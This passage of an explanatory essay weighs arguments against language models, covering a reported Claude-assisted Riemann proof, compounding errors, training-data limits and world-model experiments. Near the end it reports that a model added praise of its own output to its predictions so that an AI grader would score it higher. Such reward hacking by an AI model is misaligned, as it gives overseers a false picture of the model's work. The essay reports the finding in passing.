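Alpöge's four-page note describes the division of labour fairly specifically. The work started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers.

Stepanov's method is a way to prove an upper limit on how many solutions an equation can have. One builds a polynomial that is zero to a high order at every solution, meaning that its first several derivatives are zero there too. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting each zero as many times as its order. So if the polynomial has a zero of order m at every solution, there are at most d/m solutions. But the method needs derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

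Alpöge had seen two quite different ideas work together in a toy problem and looked for a similar situation in number theory. This led to a substitute for the missing derivatives, a long chain of "theta lifts", which turn one highly symmetric function into another. In the parts of the note that Mowshowitz quotes, the example of Claude's contribution is the length of the chain. Claude proposed using √X lifts to control the primes up to X, so primes up to a million need a chain of a thousand lifts. Alpöge writes that Claude made tens of equally surprising suggestions and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

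This account calls for some caution, partly because its author works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge admits in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and warns that his description of them "might make zero sense". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reports that an expert said much the same, more bluntly. The column also judges that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model.

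The proof is therefore a poor example of a language model working alone. The October manuscripts are better evidence for that, since in most cases one prompt was all the human help the model got. For how far a model can take an argument once someone has pointed it in the right direction, the Riemann proof is the best evidence there is. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the problem, doubted that any human was about to find it, as The Standard's *Anthropic researcher says Claude solved math's greatest riddle* reports. (Alessandro Maria Masullo, a researcher at Stanford, had been working on a different proof without AI, but the draft of more than 900 pages still had gaps.)

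It is harder to say how original the mathematics is. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof, which people had toyed with but never put together. The full proof looked to him as if it had "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to tell whether the work is a deep conceptual advance or a skilful use of existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, said that mathematicians know it is correct without knowing what it is. All three spoke to Hindustan Times for *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

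Tony Zador, who is not a mathematician, tried to measure the breadth of the Riemann proof. For *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he sorted the files of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof drew on 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps joined two different fields. Zador thinks this resembles a chess computer's brute-force search, but across the literature of every field at once. He reports that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof.

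These numbers deserve only modest weight, because an automatic procedure assigned the fields mostly from file names, and a proof of 17 million lines has more room to draw on different fields than a short one. Devangshu Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has since compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines, but nobody knows whether the shorter version would draw on as wide a range of fields. Still, the pattern fits what Keating saw in the quasi-Riemann proof. In March, Tao had said that the hypothesis would probably take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, and for now the second looks more likely.

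Whether Claude got there by connecting existing ideas doesn't matter for the claim that a model can only give back what people wrote. In 2023 Cunningham could not find one clear-cut question that a language model answered correctly and no human could, and there are now hundreds. The distinction matters more for predictions about superintelligence, because the supply of connections between existing ideas is enormous but depends on concepts that people have already invented. Even that supply is no longer purely human, since Alpöge's timeline of the work begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6.

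### Do errors compound?

LeCun used to argue that such long chains of reasoning were mathematically out of reach for a model that writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of being a mistake from which the answer can't recover, and that the mistakes are independent. Then the probability that n tokens are all right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001 and n = 10,000, this comes to 0.000045, or about one chance in 22,000. Making e ten times smaller only lets the model write ten times as much before the probability falls to the same level.

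The algebra is correct, but the argument wrongly assumes that mistakes can't be corrected. Suppose the same 10,000 tokens are divided into 100 steps of 100 tokens each. Each step has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent, of being right on the first attempt. If a reliable checker inspects each step and the model can rewrite a bad one, with up to five attempts in all, the chance that all five fail is about 8 in a million. The whole chain then succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, and the model writes only about a tenth more than before.

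The Riemann proof is a larger example. If each line of Lean had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the chance that all 17 million lines were correct would be about one in 24 million. They are all correct because Lean reports errors, which a person or a machine can then fix.

A model can also abandon an attempt. In August, Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reported that Claude failed but improved on an older result about the zeta function. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from the logs of the work, lists sixty launches and includes a section on starting over. The final argument didn't have to include any of the false starts.

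Independence also fails in a less welcome way. If a model gets a step wrong because it misunderstands something, it may make the same mistake on all five attempts, and rewriting gains nothing. The best outcome then is that the model notices it has failed. Noam Brown of OpenAI recalled a Stanford professor who tried the same unsolved problem on each new model and always got a wrong proof, until in July 2025 a model answered that it could not solve the problem. *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better at knowing its own limits*, in The Decoder, treats this as progress, and it is progress for long chains of work.

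The result depends heavily on how well the checker works. If it misses one bad step in ten, the same 100-step chain is entirely right only about 35 per cent of the time, even with unlimited rewriting. If it misses half of the bad steps, the figure drops to 0.6 per cent, which is far better than one in 22,000 but too low for a long project. LeCun's formula therefore still holds in a weaker form, in which e is the rate of uncaught mistakes.

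### Where no program can check the answer

In October 2026 LeCun gave a different reply to the mathematical results, arguing that mathematics and code are special because they are made of symbols and a computer can check them automatically. Both observations are true. A Lean proof consists entirely of text, whereas a written recipe leaves out most of what happens during cooking. The calculation above shows how much a model gains from a checker that never errs.

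In a summer 2025 essay, Marcus argued that the best models had come to rely on symbolic tools, such as programs that run code, and that this vindicated his case for hybrid designs. That same summer, however, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, without code, the internet or mathematical software. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* contrasts that result with Marcus's essay.

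The Riemann proof gives Marcus a better case, since hardly anyone would have believed it without Lean. But Lean's kernel only checks steps, so the chain of theta lifts and its length did not come from it. Establishing the proof required both a network and a symbolic checker, but every idea that did not come from Alpöge or the earlier literature came from the network. On Byrnes's broad definition, this kind of hybrid is still a language model, not an alternative to one. The more serious possibility is that such models become superhuman only where a checker exists to train them.

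Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Other intellectual work varies in how easily it can be tested. A simulator can test a chip design in hours, a drug trial takes years, and a government that adopts an economic policy never learns what would have happened without it. Where no reliable test is available, developers can use human graders or another model, but then they reward whatever convinces the grader, including errors the grader misses.

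There is little direct evidence that skill in checkable work carries over to other work. The olympiad result is one favourable sign. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former medallists graded them by hand. A month earlier, Tao had doubted that this was feasible, because nobody could hire enough people to grade such proofs during training. OpenAI said it had not trained the model specifically for the olympiad, and that the same reinforcement learning system had helped to train its ChatGPT Agent. That suggests some carry-over, though only from one kind of mathematics to another and to tasks on a computer. When Marcus asked how well the methods would transfer to other sciences, OpenAI did not answer. Understanding AI, a newsletter, says nobody knows whether models will end up solving the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding.

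Even within mathematics, models have done less well at work that no program can grade. Tao has argued that mathematicians should now care less about who proves a theorem first and more about what he calls digestion, which includes explaining a result and giving it "its right proof rather than its first proof" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Claude produced a valid proof of the most famous conjecture in the subject, along with a quarter of a million pages of explanation that its co-discoverer called "slop". Part of the difficulty may be that the argument is enormous and anyone would struggle to explain it, but researchers have also complained about AI explanations of much shorter arguments. Developers could train models to write valid proofs, which Lean can check, or shorter ones, which a line count can check, but neither check measures whether a reader understands the proof.

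## Does text carry too little information, and is it running out?

Outside mathematics, code and other work that a program can check, a language model still gets most of what it knows from text. Two more training-data arguments concern a claimed shortage of text. The quantity argument is that text carries too little information to teach a machine what a small child already knows. The exhaustion argument is that text teaches models well enough, but developers are about to run out of it.

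### LeCun's byte count

LeCun makes the quantity argument with a calculation that has changed over the years. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* gives the March 2024 version. A language model's training text came to about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at LeCun's estimate of 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, fifty times as much as the text. LeCun concluded that most of what people know comes from observing and interacting with the world, not from language.

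When LeCun spoke at the RAISE Summit in Paris in 2026, the child was no longer ahead of text. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports the newer figures as 10¹⁴ bytes of text, or 400,000 years of reading, and about the same amount through a child's eyes. The totals are easy to reproduce, since thirty trillion tokens at 3 bytes each come to 9 × 10¹³ bytes, and 2 megabytes a second for 16,000 hours comes to 1.15 × 10¹⁴. Since 2024, the figure for text has grown about fivefold and the estimate for the eyes has shrunk about tenfold. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, a forum post that checks the 2024 numbers, cites the lower rate of about 2 megabytes a second and adds that the real information content is probably orders of magnitude lower still.

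The total depends heavily on where you measure it. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) calculates the rate at several points between the eye and behaviour. One eye has about 6 million cones, a type of light-sensitive cell, and each can transmit about 270 bits a second, for a total of 1.6 gigabits a second. The retina then compresses the signal, which leaves the eye through about a million nerve fibres. At 50 spikes a second each and 2 bits a spike, the fibres carry at most 100 megabits a second.

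People use this information at a far lower rate. An advanced typist types two words a second, or about ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. People who memorise a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded take in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second. Reading is somewhat faster, at 28 to 45 bits a second, but Zheng and Meister take 10 bits a second as the typical rate for human behaviour.

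Over a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours, these rates add up as follows:

| Where one measures | Rate | Total in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye | 1.6 gigabits a second | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Optic nerve of one eye, at most | 100 megabits a second | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Both optic nerves, lower estimate | 2 megabytes a second | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Behaviour | 10 bits a second | 7 × 10⁷ |

By the estimate on the last line, four years of childhood come to about 6 × 10⁸ bits, which would fill about a tenth of a compact disc. Text shrinks much less under the same treatment. English takes one byte per character to store and carries roughly 1 bit of information per character, so 10¹⁴ bytes of it hold about 10¹⁴ bits. The total for text is therefore more than 170,000 times the child's, whereas LeCun's comparison had them about equal.

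That comparison isn't fair either. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10 bits measure how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second. In typing, that includes which key someone presses but not how hard they press it. The number describes only performance on a task, and a child might learn a good deal from seeing things that no task draws on.

Zheng and Meister doubt that this hidden learning adds much information. They cite an experiment in which the visual cortex of kittens raised among vertical stripes partly rewired itself to match. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, so a brain that learned this perfectly would have gained log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But this calculation covers only the angles of edges. LeCun is more interested in lessons such as what happens to a dropped cup, and it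 is hard to say how many bits those take.

People blind from birth receive none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, yet they grow up as intelligent as anyone else, so human-level intelligence can't require that data. This doesn't show that text would be enough, because blind children also hear, touch and move around. LeCun's broader claim is that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, though he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it could be a simulated one.

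### Bytes are not lessons

Fridman objected to LeCun that language is already compressed. LeCun replied that language is only an approximate record of what people perceive, and that someone building something out of wood relies on a mental model that has little to do with words. Both points seem right, but neither helps measure how much information text carries.

Part of the trouble with video is that most of each frame repeats the one before, so each new frame adds very little information. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a founder of the company Physical Intelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that the same is true of a robot's experience, which has an enormous number of raw bytes but probably a low information density. Some repetition is necessary, however, because a system that learns by prediction needs regularities to find, and it would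 learn nothing from pure noise, which has no repetition.

The larger problem is unpredictable detail that nobody needs, such as the exact texture of a carpet. Compression doesn't remove this detail. A high-quality YouTube stream still takes about 8 million bits a second after compression, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. A good part of that is used to make surfaces look right. So even after perfect compression, a byte count measures how surprising the data are, not how much there is to learn from them.

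An important lesson can also take up almost no space. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes eight-month-olds in high chairs who throw their toys on the floor one after another and watch them fall. An infant may need many trials to be sure that things fall when you let go, but that lesson fits in a short sentence, and the internet contains it in many forms. A model that reads the sentence may or may not understand it as the infant does, and we can't find out by counting bytes.

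### Why haven't video models caught up?

Raw quantity does not seem to be the obstacle, since video carries far more data than text and models trained on it have not overtaken language models. Levine points out that people thought of building intelligence by predicting video before they thought of doing it with text. Video models now produce impressive clips, but as of 2025, when he gave the interview, their training had not given them the kind of understanding that would make them useful for much else.

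*Language Models in Plato's Cave* (Levine, 2025) proposes a reason: language models copy some of the mind's abilities from human writing. People have worked out useful ways of representing the world, and their writing is full of the results. A model that predicts the writing can pick up those representations without finding out how people acquired them, a shortcut that video doesn't offer. Levine therefore describes training a language model as "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". On this account, the models' success with a simple learning algorithm need not mean that the mind uses a similar one.

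In the interview he illustrates the difference with a camera pointed out of a window. A model that has to predict everything in view could learn how people behave in crowds. It could equally well learn about the ice particles in the clouds, and might spend decades on those before it learned about the people. With text, a writer has already decided what was worth mentioning.

This explanation weakens the quantity argument, because most of video's extra bytes record things no one would have bothered to write down. It also gives reason to doubt that language models will become superintelligent. If a model has copied the products of human learning but not the ability to learn, it should struggle wherever there is nothing to copy. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts against a strict version of that worry, since nobody had written it down. But developers also reward such models for passing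 automatic checks, and Levine's point is about what prediction alone provides.

The best answer to Levine is that developers trained video models to predict the wrong thing. LeCun worked on predicting video for at least ten years before text prediction took off, and admits to being surprised at how well the method works for text. He argues that a language model can list a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 of them, but that nothing similar is possible for video. The number of possible colour pictures of just 256 by 256 pixels has more than 470,000 digits.

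Developers can get around the size of that number by cutting each frame into patches and predicting them one at a time, like tokens. LeCun says people have tried this and it doesn't work very well. When a camera pans across a room, nothing in the earlier frames determines which painting will come into view, and a model that has to predict every pixel produces a blurry average. He proposes having the model predict an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable details, much as the gas laws relate pressure to temperature without including the position of every molecule.

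On this account, video models have failed because predicting pixels is a poor way to learn from video, and a better method might learn much more from the same footage. LeCun and Levine agree more than they seem to, since both think that the people who write text have already done the hard work of abstraction. They differ over how a model could do that work for video. Levine suggests giving it a purpose. Someone who watches a year of sport and only then finds out that they have to play tennis will have learned much less than someone who knew from the start. Similarly, a robot with a job to do has a reason to ignore details that don't affect the job, such as clouds.

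Other researchers still pursue models that generate video. *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* proposes that training on video gives them strong expectations about structure and motion, which could help them adapt to a wide range of tasks. If any of these approaches produced a system that reasons well without having learned from text, that would be strong evidence against Levine's account, which implies that copying people was the essential step.

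Even if the quantity argument is right and text leaves out too much, developers can add the missing data without giving up language models. Levine's own company builds its robot controller on Gemma, an open language model from Google, and attaches one module for vision and another for movement. He says the result is still structurally a transformer from end to end. Meeting LeCun's objection to predicting pixels takes more than added data, because it requires a different training objective, but a transformer can learn from that objective too.

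### Children need far fewer words

The example of the four-year-old better supports an argument about how efficiently children learn. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, notes that children in their first years hear at most a few thousand words a day. Even at a generous 20,000 a day, a child would hear fewer than a hundred million words by the age of thirteen. Thirty trillion tokens are roughly 22 trillion words, more than 200,000 times as many.

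Some of this gap exists because developers want a model to know nearly everything, so they have it read nearly everything. No teenager knows organic chemistry, Portuguese tax law and forty programming languages. A fairer comparison would give a model only as many words as a child gets and test it on what a learner could pick up from that many.

This is roughly what the BabyLM Challenge does. It is an annual competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, with a smaller division limited to 10 million. The organisers supply a collection that includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and Simple English Wikipedia. In 2025 they also limited models to ten passes through the full 100 million words.

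The results suggest that a model can learn a good deal of language without trillions of words. In the first edition, the winners outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the most popular approach in 2025 was to arrange the training text in a helpful order, but the most effective ones changed the architecture or the training itself. The winners included a text diffusion model, a network that sends different inputs to different specialised parts, and a model that learned by reinforcement from a larger teacher.

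Small models still miss things that children master. In tests on sentences such as "I know what the cat chased", where "what" is the object of "chased" but comes before it, models trained on child-oriented text learned the pattern only partly and often failed to extend it to new constructions. The organisers also found that training on 100 million words is not enough for a model to reliably learn a new task from its prompt. Earlier research had traced part of that skill to a circuit that forms only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. This complicates the charge of inefficiency, because a large model can learn a new task from a handful of examples, but only after training on an enormous amount of text.

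LeCun would say that a child needs few words because it has spent years watching the world. If so, images should help a model that is short of text. BabyLM has a division that tests this, in which half of the 100 million words are paired with 2.9 million images. In 2024 no entry beat the organisers' own image-and-text models, and in 2025 Charpentier and colleagues found that such models were still difficult to train and generally scored below those in the text-only division. This is only weak evidence against LeCun, because the text in the image half consists of captions, which replace conversation and stories, and captioned photographs are very different from what a child sees while growing up. The organisers suspect that the division's design is partly responsible for these results.

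In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore on and off between the ages of six months and two years. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network picked the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. So a general-purpose learner can connect some words to things using a very small part of one child's experience. The network still fell far short of a two-year-old's grasp of language, and the later BabyLM results don't suggest that adding pictures has closed the gap.

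Nobody has established why children learn so much from so little. They may have a better learning algorithm, as Byrnes believes, or a head start from evolution, or both. But a less efficient learner can still reach the same level if it has enough material and can read it fast enough. Inefficiency becomes a problem when material is scarce, either because the subject is new or because the learner has already read everything available.

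### What happens when the text runs out?

In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and forecast that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens uses a tenth of that stock.

The scaling law that Williamson gives shows why ten times more data would bring only a limited improvement. In that formula, the part of the loss due to limited data is B·D^(−β), where D is the amount of data. If β is 0.3, ten times the data cuts this part in half. A developer who went from 30 trillion tokens to all 300 trillion would halve it once, and halving it again would take 3,000 trillion tokens, which don't exist.

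The obvious response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text more than once. This risks overfitting, where the model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. A standard defence is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so that a parameter stays large only if the data keep reinforcing it. As a result, the model tends to lose quirks of a single page and keep patterns that appear throughout the text.

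In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 257 million parameters repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Its loss on new text was 3.88 with the usual amount of weight decay and 3.42 with much stronger decay. These losses are equivalent to choosing blindly among 48 and 31 tokens, respectively.

Xu and colleagues also compared ordinary language models with text diffusion models, which earlier studies had found to cope better with repeated data. Most of this apparent advantage, which had looked like a reason to switch designs, came from poor tuning of the ordinary models. Xu and colleagues first reproduced the advantage, with losses of 3.60 for diffusion models and 3.88 for ordinary ones. When they gave both kinds strong weight decay, the losses fell to 3.48 and 3.42, which are nearly equal.

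They also borrowed a technique from the diffusion models. They hid random tokens in a second copy of the text and had the model predict the next token from that copy as well. This lowered the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the technique has the same effect as having about 1.3 times as much data. In the formula above, with β at 0.3, that would remove about 8 per cent of the loss due to limited data. Matching a tenfold increase in text would take about nine improvements of this size, if their gains multiplied.

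The usual scaling law adds the effects of model size and data together, so a shortage of text should worsen a large model's predictions no more than a small one's. In their experiments, it worsened the large models' predictions more. If that also holds at full scale, making models bigger will help less and less as new text runs out.

Changing a model's architecture can help a little. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tested looped transformers, which pass their input through the same block of layers several times. A looped transformer that predicts text is still a language model, but looping makes the network deeper without adding parameters that it could use to memorise the text. In ten passes over 100 million tokens, looped models needed 2.2 times less computing to match the best result of a well-tuned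 standard transformer. Looping saved computing rather than text, although using more loops did reduce overfitting.

All these experiments are tiny. The largest dataset Xu and colleagues used had 400 million unique tokens, and 30 trillion is 75,000 times more. The experiments show that the ordinary methods of 2024 missed much of what models could learn from repeated text, but they don't show how much of it a leading laboratory could recover.

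The other way to increase the supply of text is to have models write more of it. Chen and colleagues mention HRM-Text, a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 40 billion real and synthetic tokens for about $1,500. On reasoning tests, it competes with open models two to seven times its size. The apparent gain in efficiency is large, since 40 billion tokens is about one-750th of 30 trillion, but it is hard to tell how much the method contributed because the model learned from pairs of instructions and answers rather than ordinary prose. If a larger model wrote the synthetic part, some of the saving also depends on the text used to train that larger model.

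A more basic limitation of synthetic text is that a model gets no new facts about the world from training on its own unfiltered writing. Automatic checks can pick out correct proofs and programs, but they can't supply a reliable account of last year's harvest or of a disease nobody has studied. So synthetic text will probably relieve the shortage most in the subjects where models are already strongest.

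If Epoch's forecast is right, the first stage of training will become harder to improve, and developers will have to rely more on reinforcement learning, other kinds of data and better use of old text. None of these requires them to abandon the transformer. The shortage doesn't clearly favour the alternatives either. Video is plentiful, but recordings of robots acting and observing the results are scarce. Levine estimated in 2025 that his company's collection was between a tenth and a hundredth the size of the datasets that developers use to train models on text and images together.

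## Can a model learn how the world works from text?

An older objection to language models would remain even with unlimited text. According to this grounding objection, a language model learns how people talk about the world rather than how the world works. A model that reads the word "cup" has never seen, held or dropped one. It has learned the word only through other words, such as "saucer", "tea" and "spill", which it learned in the same way. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared this to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

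In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) put the objection in terms of probability. A state of the world s produces a text x with probability P(x | s), and many states can produce the same text. "The cup is on the table" fits a full cup, an empty cup and a cup about to fall off the edge. More text may not remove the ambiguity. They also point out that text mostly records what happened, while an agent needs to know what would happen if it acted. Someone who had only read weather diaries might learn that rain follows a falling barometer, but not that pushing the needle down doesn't affect the weather.

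The usual reply is that the world helped produce the text, so a model can predict the text better by working out what was happening in the world. Doctors' case notes, for example, are easier to predict with a theory of the disease. Millions of sentences about cups that fill, tip and break narrow down how cups behave far more than one sentence could. Alaswad and colleagues accept much of this argument and describe language as a trace of the world's dynamics. But they worry that next-token training doesn't guarantee that a model will recover those dynamics, since a shortcut may predict the text about as well.

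Their own experiment supports the reply at least as much as the objection. They described a game called FLUX in ordinary language, turned the rules into a program, and trained reinforcement learning agents inside it. The agents won about 79 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for language models that played from text. But the agents had practised, and they could read the exact state of the game from the program. The program came from the written rules, so the text did contain a complete model of this small world, which the language models failed to use well.

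### Othello boards and planetary orbits

Board games allow a cleaner test, because researchers know exactly what there is to learn. In an experiment published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move in records of Othello games. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, in order, with no board or rules. The researchers then trained small separate networks, called probes, which could work out from the transformer's internal activity which squares held which colour. When the researchers edited that activity to represent a different board, the transformer's predictions changed to suit the new board.

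A probe shows that a model contains information about the board, but not how much the model relies on it when learning something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this. The researchers trained several kinds of network on 20 million Othello games, after which the transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. They then labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned the model on 100 examples, and checked its answers for other sequences of moves. If the model relied on the board, it should have given the same answer for any two sequences that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70. It also tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. It seems to have learned enough about the board to tell which moves were legal, which was all its training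 rewarded.

In the same study, Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to judge which colour had more pieces on the board. It was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for an identical network that had never learned to predict Othello moves. Predicting moves had therefore taught the model a good deal about boards that it could use for a new task, even if it had not learned a clean representation of the board.

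Their experiment with planets gave a more striking result. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, and the same law also covers falling apples and tides. Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. The predictions were nearly perfect. To find out whether the model had got as far as Newton, they fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

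F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. A light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass, so the researchers supplied two true force values from each test system. That left only the effect of distance to work out, and a planet twice as far from its sun feels a quarter of the force. The model still did badly. A program that searched for the formula behind its predictions found a different nonsensical law for each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). When the researchers instead used a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

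The transformer in this result learned from coordinates, not text, though people often cite the result against language models. It counts at least as much against the hope that a machine will discover physics by watching things move. Newton's law appears many times in a language model's training text, so the model only needs to apply it. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of whether OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could do so. They gave each model a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without mentioning that these ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other moments were poor, which suggests that models of early 2025 could recite the law but didn't recognise an unlabelled case of it.

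### Why good predictions can miss the law

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit model's failure to its input. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. The model started training with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it never learned an accurate map. Without accurate distances, it could not have found a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used a simplified version of the problem, gave their transformer ordinary numbers instead of bins, and added noise to the training data so that it would learn to recover from small errors. This transformer represented ellipses almost perfectly but forces only roughly.

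What finally produced forces was a shorter view of the past. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²

where a is the acceleration that gravity causes. The last two positions supply the first two terms. They are too few to trace an ellipse through, so a model that sees nothing else has to work out the acceleration. When Liu and colleagues cut the model's view from 100 positions to two, probes could read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly.

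The model with the longer context made better predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The transformer could represent Newton's force, but ordinary training did not favor that representation. Learning by prediction has this weakness with any kind of data, because the most accurate predictor may not be the best explanation. Text has one advantage here, because people write their explanations down and a model that predicts text has to predict those too.

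A model can also take shortcuts when it reads about a mechanism. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) gave four models from 2023 and 2024 code for drawing diagrams of pulley systems and asked for each system's mechanical advantage, which ranged from 1 to 5. A mechanical advantage of 2 lets you lift a weight with half the force. The models were right 23 to 26 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Their estimates mostly followed the number of pulleys, which is a fair rule of thumb but fails when some of the pulleys only change the rope's direction.

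The models could usually tell a working system from a jumble of the same parts. They did no better than guessing when the useless system was neatly connected but passed no force to the weight. Models have improved so much since then that these scores don't apply to current ones. The method is still useful because it can distinguish a model that follows the rope from one that counts the wheels.

### Language models as simulators

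A more direct way to test for a world model is to give the language model the current state and an action, such as opening a kitchen drawer, and have it predict what happens next. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Word to World*, using several text-only environments. They tested large commercial models with a few examples, and trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on tens of thousands of records of agents acting in each environment.

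The first two columns of numbers below give the percentage of next states that each model predicted word for word. For the last column, agents tried to complete tasks inside the small model's simulation, and the researchers then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. A ratio of 1 means the replayed actions succeeded as often as those of agents that worked in the real environment from the start.

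| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, after training | Success ratio on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 77 | 99.9 | 0.96 |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 73 | 98.6 | 0.91 |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 49 | 70.6 | 0.92 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 57 | 79.1 | 0.67 |

The trained model did almost as well in households with new layouts and new types of room, so it had not just memorised the old ones. It did worst in the online shop, where it had to invent the results of product searches. When Li and colleagues supplied the real search results at the start, the ratio for an agent running on GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1, so the model could simulate how the shop worked but had lacked information about its stock.

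These results show that a language model can learn an environment's dynamics from the right kind of text. They are weaker evidence that ordinary web text is enough, because the highest scores came after training on records of actions and their results. Claude's scores are better evidence on whether web text is enough, although the three examples may have helped mainly by showing it the expected format.

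Alibaba's Qwen team took the same idea much further in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), training models on more than ten million records of agents using seven digital environments, including a command line, a web browser and a phone, with the screens converted to text. Another AI model scored their predictions against what actually happened. The largest version scored 58.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.4, which the Qwen team had not trained for this task, scored 58.3. Ordinary training had evidently taught GPT-5.4 nearly as much about how software behaves. Every model was worst at predicting search results, and none scored above 38 on them.

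In a separate test, the Qwen team used reinforcement learning to train a model on the command line alone. Its scores in three other text environments rose by 5 to 12 points, so some of what it learned seems to apply beyond the command line. Part of the gain could also come from learning how to get higher scores from the grader, since the team had found a model adding praise of its own output to its predictions.

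### What a capable agent must contain

The experiments so far look for a world model in a particular system. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have a world model. Their theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The chance of each outcome depends only on the current state and the action, and never changes. The agent sees the whole state and has at least two actions available. It must also be competent, meaning that for every goal of at most n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

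The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with an unknown probability P. One could ask the agent to pull the lever 100 times and achieve either of two goals, whichever it prefers: the door opens at most 30 times, or it opens more than 30 times. If the agent has to commit itself with its first action, that action reveals which outcome it treats as likelier. One then repeats the question with 31, 32 and so on. The number at which the agent switches is close to 100 × P, so its choices alone reveal the probability. In the general case, Richens and colleagues show that the error in an estimated probability P is at most

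√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

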